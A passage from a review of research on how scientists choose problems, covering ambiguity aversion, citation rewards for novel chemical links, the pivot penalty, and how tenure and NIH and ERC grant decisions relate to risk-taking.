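Franzoni and Stephan point out that ambiguity in science is often temporary. If a project's value is clear but its odds are not, they suggest that funders pay for a feasibility test and release the rest of the money once the project reaches a milestone. IceCube started this way, with $50,000 from the US National Science Foundation in 1988 to study how clear the ice was. An archaeological dig may have the opposite problem, because it is sure to find something but nobody knows whether the finds will matter. A small grant for a preview makes more sense in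 that case. If both the odds and the value are unknown, they would give institutions general funding and let researchers explore, though they present all of these ideas as untested.

Established scientists can run such tests informally. Franzoni and Stephan describe a common practice of using money left from one grant to get preliminary results for the next, which makes the new proposal less uncertain before reviewers see it. This works only for people who already have a grant. Newcomers more often have to choose a problem while its odds are still unknown, or leave it to someone with the funding to test it.

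### Why newcomers may mind more

People dislike unknown odds less in subjects they feel they understand. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) calls this the competence hypothesis and tests it in five experiments. One involved 23 students who knew a lot about either football or politics and little about the other. The students predicted the results of football games and of the 1988 US presidential election in various states, and estimated their chances of being right. They then ranked sets of three bets that were equally likely to win by their own estimates: a prediction from their strong subject, one from their weak subject, and a lottery with known odds.

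On average, the students ranked bets on their strong subject first, the lottery second and bets on their weak subject last. If they had simply disliked ambiguity, they would have ranked the lottery first. They preferred their strong subject even though those bets would have won 60% of the time and the lottery 69%, so they were giving up about 15% of their expected earnings to bet on what they knew. In another experiment, which did not ask for probabilities, 68 students valued bets on familiar facts at $7.12 on average and bets on unfamiliar ones at $5.96.

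Heath and Tversky explain this mainly by credit and blame. Experts get credit for their knowledge when they guess right, and can call the result an upset when they guess wrong. When people know little about a subject, others put their right guesses down to luck and their wrong ones down to ignorance.

This suggests that newcomers to a research field will especially dislike unknown odds. A new doctoral student may feel competent in little besides the supervisor's method. If both gave the open question a 20% chance of success, the supervisor might still be happier to try it and less embarrassed to fail. But the supervisor's confidence would not be good evidence that the question is tractable, since the football and politics experts were confident too.

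The student's surroundings may strengthen ambiguity aversion. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people showed this aversion when they compared a vague bet with a clearer one, but it seemed to disappear when they judged the vague bet alone. They argue that comparing oneself with more knowledgeable people also produces the aversion. A student who weighs an open question against a well-understood extension, in a department full of experts, makes both comparisons.

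Feeling competent may not reduce people's aversion to every kind of unknown. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) found separate effects of competence and ambiguity in three experiments. People preferred a lottery with known odds to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about their ability. A skilled researcher might therefore be comfortable not knowing whether they can carry out a difficult experiment, but still avoid a question when nobody knows whether the effect exists.

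### Evidence on scientists and other experts

There seem to be no direct tests of ambiguity aversion in scientists choosing research problems. Experiments that offer researchers projects with stated odds can measure only their attitude to risk. Most participants in Heath and Tversky's experiments were students betting small sums on questions that would soon be settled.

The nearest evidence on experts comes from actuaries, who work with probabilities for a living. Bocconi University reports an experiment with 84 actuaries at a conference in Berlin and 125 social science students. The actuaries had 13 years of experience on average but were just as averse to ambiguity as the students. Since training in probability doesn't seem to remove the aversion, there is no obvious reason to expect training in a science such as chemistry to remove it.

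Attitudes to ambiguity can also matter separately from attitudes to risk. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, had people play a game in which they could explore new options or exploit what they had already found. Players' attitudes to ambiguity predicted how they played, but their attitudes to risk did not. If scientists are similar, surveying them only about gambles with known odds could miss much of what makes them cautious.

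However, unknown odds may make long shots more attractive. Heath and Tversky describe an unpublished study by Parayre and Kahneman in which people could choose between a known 7.5% chance of winning $100 and a chance somewhere between 0 and 15%. About 74% preferred the vague chance and only 12% the known one. When the odds of winning were around 90%, more people preferred the known chance. Heath and Tversky think this reflects people's beliefs about the odds rather than a taste for or against ambiguity, because people judged vague small chances to be larger than precise ones and vague large chances to be smaller. So a student who guesses that they have a 5% chance of solving an open question may be more willing to try it than if a long record of failures showed that the chance was 5%.

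### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Savage's followers regard the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment as mistakes. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that people would give them up if they saw the bets combined. In the two-urn case, a person can toss a coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. This wins exactly half the time, whatever is in the urn, so it is as good as a bet on the known urn. Someone who prefers the known urn for both red and black would prefer it however the coin landed, and so would pay to avoid an uncertainty that the coin has already removed.

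Ellsberg replied that the coin makes it a different choice. He was interested in people who understood Savage's rules, saw that they were breaking them and still did not want to change their minds. Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg considered the minority who preferred the unknown urn just as reasonable as those who avoided it.

Raiffa's coin works because the person can bet on either colour. Researchers usually can't do this, since nobody rewards them for betting that a problem is too hard and then failing to solve it. The exception is a question whose answer would be publishable whether it is yes or no. A student who finds one has much less reason to worry about unknown odds.

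Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Jabarian (2022) reports that people may avoid ambiguity even when the option with known odds is objectively worse, a choice that is difficult to defend. But Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) found less ambiguity aversion than they expected. The theory that people treat unknown odds as equal best predicted their participants' choices.

People may also have a good reason to avoid a bet if somebody else knows more about it. A stranger who offers a bet on an urn may be the one who filled it. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* describes an experiment that removed this reason for suspicion, and the participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. Research problems aren't rigged, but a newcomer who sees experienced people avoiding an important question may reasonably suspect that they know why it is hopeless. They may also be avoiding it because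 of their own deadlines, so the newcomer should ask them before drawing conclusions about the odds.

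## What publication records show about risk, reward and choice

Unlike simulated laboratories or experiments with small bets on urns, publication records cover millions of choices that scientists made with their own careers at stake. They show how often scientists publish unusual work and how much attention it gets. But they omit projects that yielded nothing publishable, so anyone who wants to know whether the rewards of risky work justify the risk has to guess how often it fails.

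### A network of chemicals

Foster and colleagues studied 6,455,756 abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of biomedical papers. The library tags papers with the chemicals they deal with. The researchers built a network of these chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same paper. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. An algorithm then divided it into clusters of chemicals that often appear together. These clusters roughly match scientific subfields.

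Each pair of chemicals in a new paper then belongs to one of five types, which Foster and colleagues call strategies:

- A jump involves a chemical that is new to the network.
- A new consolidation joins two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge joins two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A repeat consolidation returns to a known link within a cluster.
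- A repeat bridge returns to a known link between clusters.

For example, a 2007 paper showed that a small protein fragment protects neurons against kainic acid, a nerve poison. Both substances were already known and belonged to a neurobiology cluster, but nobody had linked them, so the link was a new consolidation.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published papers repeated known links, 12.4% connected known chemicals for the first time and 1.8% introduced a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed over the period. They and the citation averages below come from the 2013 preprint. The version published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015 reached the same main conclusions, and UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the same ratio of about six repeated links to each new one.

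Research looks less cautious when counted by paper than by link. More than 60% of papers made no new connection, so fewer than 40% made at least one, according to *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a University of California press release on the 2015 version. The percentages for papers and links differ because one paper can contain many links. A paper with ten chemicals has 45 pairs, and if one of the chemicals is new, nine of those pairs are jumps and the other 36 may all be repeats.

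The categories are also only a rough guide to risk. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they count every pair of chemicals in a paper, including incidental ones. An anaesthetic given to laboratory animals could count as linked to the drug being tested. A chemist who makes the twentieth variant of a familiar compound may add a new chemical to the network with very little risk of failure. Foster and colleagues treat jumps as risky partly because they are rare in print, but jumps might also be rare because few projects call for a new chemical.

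The percentages also don't show what scientists attempt. Suppose, for simplicity, that each link is a separate project, and that repeats succeed 90% of the time, new links between known chemicals 45% and jumps 20%. To produce the published proportions, scientists would have to devote about 72% of their attempts to repeats, 21% to new links and 7% to jumps. Jumps would then make up nearly four times as large a share of attempts as of published links.

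### Whether scientists have become more cautious

Although the proportions stayed the same, Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists became more focused on established knowledge. They base this on the growth in opportunities for new work. There were 22 times as many untried links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many by 2008, so scientists who picked links at random would have published a rising share of new ones.

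Foster and colleagues estimate the change in preference with a model in which the balance between new and repeated links depends on how many of each are available and how strongly scientists favour them:

P(new) / P(repeat) = vN / ρR

N is the number of untried links between known chemicals, and R is the number of known links, counting each repetition. The weight v measures how much scientists favour new links, and ρ measures how much they favour repeated ones. The left side of the equation stayed at roughly 0.14 while N grew much faster than R, so for the equation to hold, ρ must have risen relative to v. Foster and colleagues interpret this as a growing preference for repeats.

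This interpretation depends on counting every untried pair of chemicals as an opportunity. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, so ten times as many chemicals give about a hundred times as many pairs. Nobody has a reason to study most of them. If the number of promising pairs grew only as fast as R, scientists' preferences need not have changed. Foster and colleagues reply that even if scientists could safely dismiss the overwhelming majority of pairs, they would still leave many opportunities unexplored. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that scientists became more cautious.

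### The break-even calculation

Foster and colleagues also estimate that when one strategy is ten times less probable than another, papers using the rarer one receive 2.26 more citations on average in the three years after publication. Their citation counts also vary more, so risky papers are more likely to be ignored as well as more likely to become famous. A strategy's rarity explains 29% of the variation in yearly average citations across the five strategies, but a scientist could not use this to predict how one paper will do.

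To find out whether the extra citations make up for extra failures, Foster and colleagues sort whole projects into three types. A repeat project contains nothing new, a new-link project contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a new-chemical project contains at least one new chemical. The expected number of citations from a project of type S is

E(S) = p(S) × c(S)

where p(S) is the chance that the project succeeds and c(S) is the mean number of citations if it does. Successful new-chemical projects average 12.90 citations and successful repeats average 8.38. The two types are equally rewarding when

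p(new chemical) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38

so a new-chemical project pays only if it succeeds at least 8.38/12.90, or 65%, as often as a repeat. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that repeats succeed 90% of the time.

| Type of project | Mean citations | Success rate needed, relative to a repeat | Success rate needed if repeats succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 100% | 90% |
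| New link | 11.00 | 76% | 69% |
| New chemical | 12.90 | 65% | 58% |

Foster and colleagues had no data on how often any type of project fails. They thought new-chemical projects were probably more than 35% less likely to succeed than repeats, and concluded that scientists who want citations should stick to repeats. In their abstract, they present it as a result that the extra reward does not make up for the extra risk, and Foster does the same in the University of California's press release. But that conclusion depends on their judgement about failure rates as well as on measured citation averages. Many scientists would probably share the judgement for ambitious projects, but it is less obvious for routine ones that happen to involve a new compound.

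The calculation also leaves out what researchers can salvage from a failed project. Suppose repeat projects succeed 90% of the time, and half of failed new-chemical projects can still become ordinary repeat papers with 8.38 citations each. A new-chemical project would then need only a 38% chance of achieving its main result, instead of 58%, to match a repeat project's expected citations.

A difference in duration, however, could justify caution even if the failure rates were quite similar. If a new-chemical project takes twice as long as a repeat, a scientist could do two repeats instead. To match them, the new-chemical project would have to succeed 1.3 times as often as a repeat, which is impossible if repeats succeed more than 77% of the time.

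The averages may also exaggerate what a particular scientist would gain by switching. Laboratories that can make or discover new chemicals may be better funded and better known than others, so they might get more citations whatever they worked on. To estimate the reward for risk, researchers would need to compare similar scientists, or different projects by the same scientist, and include projects that failed.

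The average of 12.90 citations is a poor guide for the doctoral student with the open question, because an answer that changed the field would get far more. If the extension has a 90% chance of success and would get 8.38 citations, an open question with a 20% chance of success would need about 38 citations to match its expected return, and one with a 5% chance would need about 151. An important result could get either number. But even if the expected returns were equal, a student with time for only one attempt would be taking a large risk with their career by choosing the open question.

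### Prizewinners and the search for fame

Repeats may be the best way to collect citations, but Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists do other work as a gamble on extraordinary success. To test this, they identified 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and collected 241,176 articles that the winners had published in the 30 years before their awards. They compared these articles with the general literature, and did the same for the most highly cited papers.

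Both groups contained more new chemicals and new links than usual. The increases were small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare such links are. Winners of the most prestigious awards, including the Nobel Prizes, stood out for introducing new chemicals and making new links within clusters, more than for connecting distant fields. Foster and colleagues propose that a new link within a cluster catches the attention of a community that already cares about the chemicals involved.

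The comparison supports a link between unusual work and unusual success, but it can't show that gambling on a prize is a good choice. Prize committees reward discoveries, so winners will have made more new connections than most scientists even if thousands of others were equally adventurous and got nowhere. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that high achievers may start more risky projects, have better foresight or simply be luckier.

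The prize data also don't reveal motives. A scientist might introduce a new chemical out of curiosity or because an existing project requires it, rather than for fame. Foster and colleagues infer the motive from the gap between the risk scientists take and the risk that would maximise citations, and the size of that gap depends on the unobserved failure rates.

### What suits scientists and what suits science

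A scientist who chooses the best problem for their own career may still add to a pattern that is bad for science. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this with a similar network of chemicals, using 30 years of papers and patents. They measured a chemical's importance by its number of links, and a problem's difficulty by the distance between its two chemicals in the network. They then worked out which general strategy would best reproduce the links scientists had published.

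In the strategy they inferred, scientists stay close to important, well-connected molecules and become more conservative over time. This is compatible with the stable proportions that Foster and colleagues found, because new links can remain the same share of the literature even as the chemicals they connect become closer together or more popular.

Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of alternative strategies on part of the network and compared how many experiments each took to uncover it. The scientists' strategy worked well at the start, when little had been tested and experiments around the important molecules often succeeded. In a mature field it was inefficient, because scientists kept returning to the same small area. The best strategies became more adventurous as a field aged.

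A later paper, *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), summarises this work and notes that conservative choices in growing, crowded fields were associated with lower rates of publishable discovery. A popular topic is therefore not always safe, since a student who joins a mature area because it is popular may find that most of the easy results are gone.

Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failures would speed up discovery, which supports Curry's point about the value of null results. But individual scientists gain little from writing up a null result, so the benefit goes mostly to their competitors.

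James Evans, who co-wrote the study, explained the conflict of interest to Inside Science by comparing scientists with venture capitalists. A venture capitalist can back many long shots because a few successes pay for the rest, but a scientist who has to raise money separately for each project can hardly spread risk. Evans suggested funding people or groups rather than individual projects, and gave the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Bell Labs as examples. Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) also reports an objection from Daniele Fanelli, who studied research practices at Stanford and was not involved in the study. Fanelli accepted the recommendations but pointed out that an observational study cannot establish why scientists choose conservative experiments. They may be responding to career and funding policies, or they may have good scientific reasons.

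Fanelli raised this objection to Rzhetsky and colleagues' study, but it applies equally to the citation study. Biomedical researchers know far more about two chemicals than their positions in a network. They may avoid a distant pair because the chemicals never meet in the body, because no instrument can detect an interaction, or because a colleague tried it and found nothing. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also finds that scientists connect only a small share of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases. It lists lack of resources, lack of interest and negative results as possible reasons. Only the first two would leave good opportunities unused.

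He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar mixture in three decades of research on interactions between the genes and proteins of baker's yeast. Researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which He and Zhang say slowed innovation. But researchers also tended to study important subjects earlier. If they study the most important subjects first, those still unexplored will be less important on average, so some of the preference for familiar subjects may be sensible.

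The statistician John Ioannidis told Inside Science that innovation is not an absolute value in science, and that synthesis and step-by-step progress can matter more than disruption. The simulations can't show whether he is right, because they measure how quickly scientists discover a network. Retesting a known link adds nothing to that network, but it may reveal that the original finding was wrong, or establish the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous.

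A choice that makes sense for an individual scientist can still be worse for science as a whole. In a model by Mandler (2011), scientists choose the projects with the highest expected value and aren't especially averse to risk, yet they may still favour slight variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually produce more. Suppose an extension is worth 10 units to the scientist who does it, while a new line is worth only 8 but would let other scientists do three further projects worth 5 each. The scientist would choose the extension, even though science would gain 23 units from the new line. Mandler concludes that secretive scientists can reduce the problem, presumably because they keep more of the follow-up work for themselves.

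So Fanelli could be right that conservative choices are rational, and Rzhetsky and colleagues could also be right that science would advance faster with fewer of them. Pooled publication records cannot settle the disagreement that matters for career pressure, which is about what would happen if the pressure eased, for example after tenure.

AI tools may further concentrate research in established areas. Musser describes a study of 41 million papers that Evans and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. In the study, researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Incentives are again difficult to separate from tractability, since established fields tend to have the large datasets that make AI useful.

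### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 25.8 million papers and found that scientists' work has less impact the further they pivot, or move away from their own earlier research. This seems to conflict with the evidence so far, which suggests that unusual papers do well if they get published.

They measure its size by comparing the journals that a scientist cites in a new paper with those the scientist cited in earlier ones. If a and b are lists of the share of references that go to each journal, then

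pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if they have no journals in common. Suppose 80% of a biologist's earlier references were to journal A and 20% to journal B, and the references in a new paper are split evenly between A and journal C. The similarity is 0.4/(0.825 × 0.707), or about 0.69, so the pivot is 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. A biologist who cited only journals they had never cited before would have a pivot of 1.

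Hill and colleagues then looked at hit papers, meaning those among the most cited 5% in their field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots from a scientist's earlier work, 7.4% were hits, about one and a half times the average of 5%. Of those with the largest pivots, 2.2% were hits, less than half the average.

Hill and colleagues found that large pivots are even rarer among the top 0.1% of papers by citations. We would expect the opposite if pivots were long shots that usually disappoint but occasionally produce something outstanding. A scientist who makes a large pivot therefore seems to face worse odds of both moderate and exceptional success, at least as measured by citations.

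The missing failures matter less here than in the break-even calculation. Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots were also less likely to be published, so counting the unpublished attempts would probably make pivots look worse.

Scientists who pivot may do worse partly because some had run out of ideas or lost their funding, and would have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore examined unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed scientists out of their areas or drew them into new ones. They again found substantial penalties for pivoting. Scientists still decided how to respond to these events, but the results make it harder to attribute the penalty entirely to researchers who were already struggling.

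The penalty appears early in careers as well as later, and has grown over the past five decades. A young scientist has less expertise to abandon, but after three years of training in one method may know almost nothing about another, and has no staff or old friends in the new field to ask for help.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the study, praises the data and the breadth of the method. However, the reviewer thinks that Hill and colleagues explored the benefits of pivoting too little, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty. The reviewer also questions measuring pivots by cited journals instead of fields, because a scientist can change topic while citing the same general journals, or cite a new journal because a field has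 acquired a new specialist one.

A scientist can't tell from a comparison of individual papers whether moving to a new area helps over a whole career. Their first paper in the area may do badly because they are still learning, while their fifth does well. By then they have a history in the area, so the fifth paper counts as a small pivot and its success adds to the measured advantage of staying put. The comparison is a better guide for someone whose next job depends on their next paper.

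### How both results can hold

Foster and colleagues measured whether a link was new to science, while Hill and colleagues measured whether a scientist's sources were new to that scientist. If a pharmacologist who has studied one receptor for ten years discovers a new compound that binds to it, the discovery is a jump in the chemical network, but the pivot may be close to zero. A heart specialist who moves into the same area and confirms a known interaction makes a large pivot but adds only a repeat link.

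James Allison's long work on CTLA-4 is a real example of the pharmacologist's position. Prizewinners also tended to make new links within clusters, which suggests that much of the most successful novelty comes from people who know an area well. However, the network shows only which cluster each chemical belongs to, not where the authors trained.

Expertise could plausibly help with novelty because a newcomer with a fresh idea may not know which findings specialists distrust, which measurements they will demand or which versions of the idea have already failed. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots make little use of established combinations of earlier knowledge. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's terms, a pivot raises execution risk even when the scientific risk is low, whereas an expert's unusual project may have high scientific risk and moderate execution risk.

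The studies also measure success differently. Foster and colleagues compare average citations in biomedical chemistry, while Hill and colleagues compare the chances of reaching the top 5% across many fields. Settling the matter would require comparing how equally novel projects turn out for people who have and have not worked in the area before, and neither study does this.

The doctoral student's extension involves little novelty and almost no pivot. The open question would be new to science, but it may not require a pivot either if the student can study it with the supervisor's methods and the literature they already know. The pivot penalty would then be no argument against it. If the student would first have to learn another field, the penalty is a reason to expect slower and weaker early papers, and the student may also be unable to answer the question.

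## How career stage and grant decisions relate to risk-taking

The American tenure system is close to a test of whether career pressure makes scientists cautious. A new assistant professor has a fixed number of years to build a record, and then the university either gives them a permanent job or makes them leave. A year after getting tenure, professors have much the same talents and tastes, but they no longer need papers to keep their jobs.

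### Before and after tenure

In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) tracked 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply and typically peaked in the year before tenure. After that, people in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry kept publishing at close to their peak rate, while output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. Publication rates also became more alike across faculty members as tenure approached, then drifted apart afterwards, as they might if a deadline pushed everyone to reach a similar minimum.

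Output changes with age anyway, so Tripodi and colleagues checked whether the turn really coincided with tenure. They found it at the same point for people who got tenure six years after their doctorate and for people who took fourteen. They also examined four comparison groups:

- graduates of similar doctoral programmes in the same years who did not have tenure by the end of the study
- graduates of similar programmes who moved to Europe, where academic contracts work differently
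- graduates of similar programmes who joined US government organisations such as national laboratories
- faculty at two large US universities whose posts were not eligible for tenure

Publication rates in these groups changed smoothly, without the sharp turn. This is good evidence that the deadline affects how much people publish, but not proof, because people who enter the tenure track differ from those who don't.

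The evidence that tenure changes which problems faculty choose is weaker. Tripodi and colleagues grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of faculty took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one. Nearly everyone continued with at least one old topic. These numbers are hard to judge without a baseline, because many scientists would start something new in any five years. The four comparisons don't provide that baseline because they concern publication rates.

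After tenure, researchers also tended to publish a higher share of novel papers and to be more likely to publish their most novel one. Tripodi and colleagues count a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the journal pairs in its reference list appear together less often than chance would predict. The share of hit papers and the number of hits per year both fell. Tripodi and colleagues think this fits the idea that tenure encourages riskier work, but they describe the results as correlational and found no obvious sharp break in novelty at tenure.

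A gradual rise in novelty could come from experience, since people who have read more widely can combine more distant sources. But an effect of tenure might also look gradual, because projects that began before tenure produce papers for years afterwards. Newly tenured professors also still need grants and work with students and postdocs who have their own deadlines.

The fall in hits is even harder to interpret, because everyone in the study got tenure and committees presumably favour people with hits. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a 40% chance of a hit in any five years, and committees give tenure to the 400 who had one and to half of the other 600. Of the 700 people with tenure, 57% had a hit in the five years before, but only 40% will have one in the next five, even if they work as before. This selection effect could produce at least part of the fall. If committees also prefer conventional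 work, selection could produce part of the rise in novelty too. Some professors may also put less effort into each paper once their jobs are safe, as Gross and Bergstrom's model would predict.

After tenure, papers on new topics were more likely to be hits than papers that continued old ones. This may be compatible with the pivot penalty, because the finding covers only the roughly 5,000 people who managed to establish a new topic, and a topic can be new to someone without being far from their earlier work. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that old topics were yielding diminishing returns. If so, some professors may change topic because the old one has become less productive, and would have done so even without tenure.

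The lack of a clearer rise in novelty at tenure suggests that fear of losing one's job is not the only cause of scientists' caution. Taste may also contribute, and tenured scientists may remain cautious because they still have to raise money.

### Whether risky grants lose their renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2015. A cycle usually lasts three to five years, after which the scientist can compete for a renewal. About 45% of cycles led to one. They used the papers each grant produced to measure its risk in four ways. They then compared renewal rates for risky and safe grants, adjusting for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution's NIH funding, and the review panel.

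The table gives results from the February 2025 version of the study. The last column also adjusts for the number of papers the scientist published during the cycle and the standing of the journals.

| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Shortfall in renewals, riskiest against safest tenth (percentage points) | Shortfall after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
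| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the sources it built on | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Combinations of keywords that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Combinations of keywords found in no other funded proposal before the same panel that year | 4.0 | 3.0 |

By the first measure, an estimated 51% or so of the safest tenth of grants are renewed, compared with about 46% of those in the middle and 42% of the riskiest tenth. That is a real disadvantage for someone whose laboratory depends on the grant, but many risky grants are still renewed.

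The first column of results is more useful to a scientist who wants to know how much a risky project might hurt them, because it includes the harm from publishing fewer or less prestigious papers. The second is closer to how panels treat risky and safe work with similar publications. In that column, the penalty for extreme outcomes is less than half as large, so part of the penalty seems to be for a thinner publication record. The penalty for pivoting is larger, which suggests that panels want more of the work they already know.

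The disruption measure ranks each grant's most disruptive paper against all biomedical papers from the same year, so its "tenths" are not tenths of the grants. Most of the 11.1 points come from unusually high renewal rates for the least disruptive grants. After the adjustment for publications, the most disruptive grants did slightly better than those in the middle.

Newcomers seem to lose more by taking risks. When the gap between a grant's best and worst papers widened by ten percentiles, renewal rates fell by about 1.2 percentage points for experienced investigators and 1.6 for people on their first R01 or equivalent. The penalty for standing out was about 80% larger for new investigators. The extra penalty for pivoting was smaller, and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for publications. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that new investigators may have to pivot somewhat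 to show independence from their mentors. Members of the National Academy of Sciences appeared to face a smaller penalty by most measures, though there were too few for precise estimates.

In the abstract of a later revision of the study, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as something a scientist chooses beforehand. They keep the four measures and again find that risky grants are renewed less often on all four, with a larger penalty for new investigators.

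Neither version shows that risk itself causes the lower rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not read the renewal proposals, so they had to assume that a project that took risks in one cycle would take them in the next. They also could not distinguish scientists whose renewal applications were rejected from those who never applied. Scientists who moved into a new area may have applied for a new grant instead of a renewal, and their missing renewals would look like a penalty for pivoting.

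Other gaps in the data probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. The study leaves out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. It also leaves out scientists whose first proposal the NIH rejected, and those who saved their boldest ideas for another funder.

Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because it is bigger in more novel areas, where nobody yet knows what the work is worth and exploration should be most useful. Among renewed grants, papers from the riskier ones also tended to receive more citations in patents. We would expect this if panels held risky work to a higher standard, although for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed after the adjustment for publications.

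The doctoral student with the open question will not apply for an R01, but the supervisor may, and two years without a paper would weaken both the student's thesis and the supervisor's case for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that young researchers who train under NIH-funded mentors may absorb a preference for safer projects. If so, grant pressure could affect students' choices long before they write a proposal.

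### A funder that asked for risk

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last about five years and average two million euros. Panels have full control over whom they fund, and the council reminds them of its mission to support such research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) tested whether the panels favoured applicants who took risks, using a sample of 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013.

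They could not read the proposals either, so they looked at what applicants had published in the previous five years. They counted an applicant as a risk-taker if at least one of these papers was in the top 1% of its field and year for novelty. Such a paper cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and the journals were far apart. About 14% of applicants had one. This measures novelty rather than risk itself, although earlier research had found that such papers are unusually likely both to become highly cited and to be ignored. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), therefore calls the work novel instead of risky.

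In the raw figures, applicants with a highly novel paper did about as well overall as other applicants. But they were more likely to have a paper among the most cited 1%, which panels strongly favoured. Veugelers and colleagues found the penalty for novelty when they compared applicants with similar citation records, publication counts and backgrounds.

The next table converts their estimates into approximate chances of funding. It assumes that an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10% chance, which is close to the overall success rate.

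| Papers from the previous five years | Early-career applicant | Established applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 6% | 8% |
| Both kinds | 16% | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 21% | 20% |

Early-career applicants with a highly novel record and no highly cited paper were the least likely to be funded. Among established applicants, the penalty for the same kind of record was too small to distinguish from zero. But early-career applicants with both novel work and a highly cited paper did much better than those with neither. Panels seem to have been wary mainly of novel work that had not yet been highly cited. This works against newcomers, because novel papers tend to take longer to attract citations and newcomers' papers have had less time to do so.

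Veugelers and colleagues conclude that the penalty is larger for early-career applicants, but this finding is fragile. Across all applicants, the estimated penalties for the two career stages differ by less than half the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain the gap. Veugelers and colleagues found the gap in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. The gap shrank when they counted the top 5% of papers as highly novel, and vanished when they used a measure of unusual journal combinations similar to the one in the tenure study. The published version adds that the penalty was especially strong for applicants outside the top host institutions.

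Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), cited by Veugelers and colleagues, compared Japanese funding schemes and found that competitive project grants were more likely to select novel ideas from senior researchers and men than from junior researchers and women. Together with the NIH results, this makes it plausible that newcomers have less freedom to be unconventional, although the ERC data are weak evidence for it.

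### Why novelty helped at one funder and hurt at the other

At the NIH, novel grants had an advantage about as large as the penalty for risky ones, whereas the ERC's panels seem to have penalised novelty. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measure different kinds of novelty. In the NIH study, Azoulay and Greenblatt count how many of a grant's keyword pairs first appeared in any biomedical paper within the previous three years. A laboratory could score highly by joining a fast-growing topic early, which reviewers might see as up to date. The ERC study counted applicants as highly novel only if they had a paper that joined distant parts of the literature for the first time.

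In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals with more new keyword combinations, and that the most novel proposals accounted for the effect. A moderate amount of novelty may therefore be safe, or even useful, for a young scientist's career. Extending a supervisor's method to a new and popular topic could provide that much novelty, while a proposal to work on an open question might look strange to a review panel.

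### What rejected applicants did next

In the ERC study, Veugelers and colleagues also followed applicants for up to five years after they applied. Young scientists who reached the second round and then failed became less likely to publish highly novel papers, while successful ones became slightly more likely to. The researchers cautiously call this a "lesson learned". About 37% of unsuccessful applicants for the grants aimed at the youngest researchers applied again, so they had a reason to produce a record that panels would like.

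If this is right, it is some of the most direct evidence that funding decisions change what scientists choose to work on, because the study compares the same people before and after a rejection. But rejected applicants also had less money, so they may have given up exploratory work first, whatever they thought of the panels. The drop in novelty among rejected applicants is only marginally significant on its own, and the effect disappeared in the life sciences and under the broader definitions of novelty. Veugelers and colleagues interpret the result under broader definitions as a sign that rejected applicants avoided extremely novel work but continued with moderately novel work.

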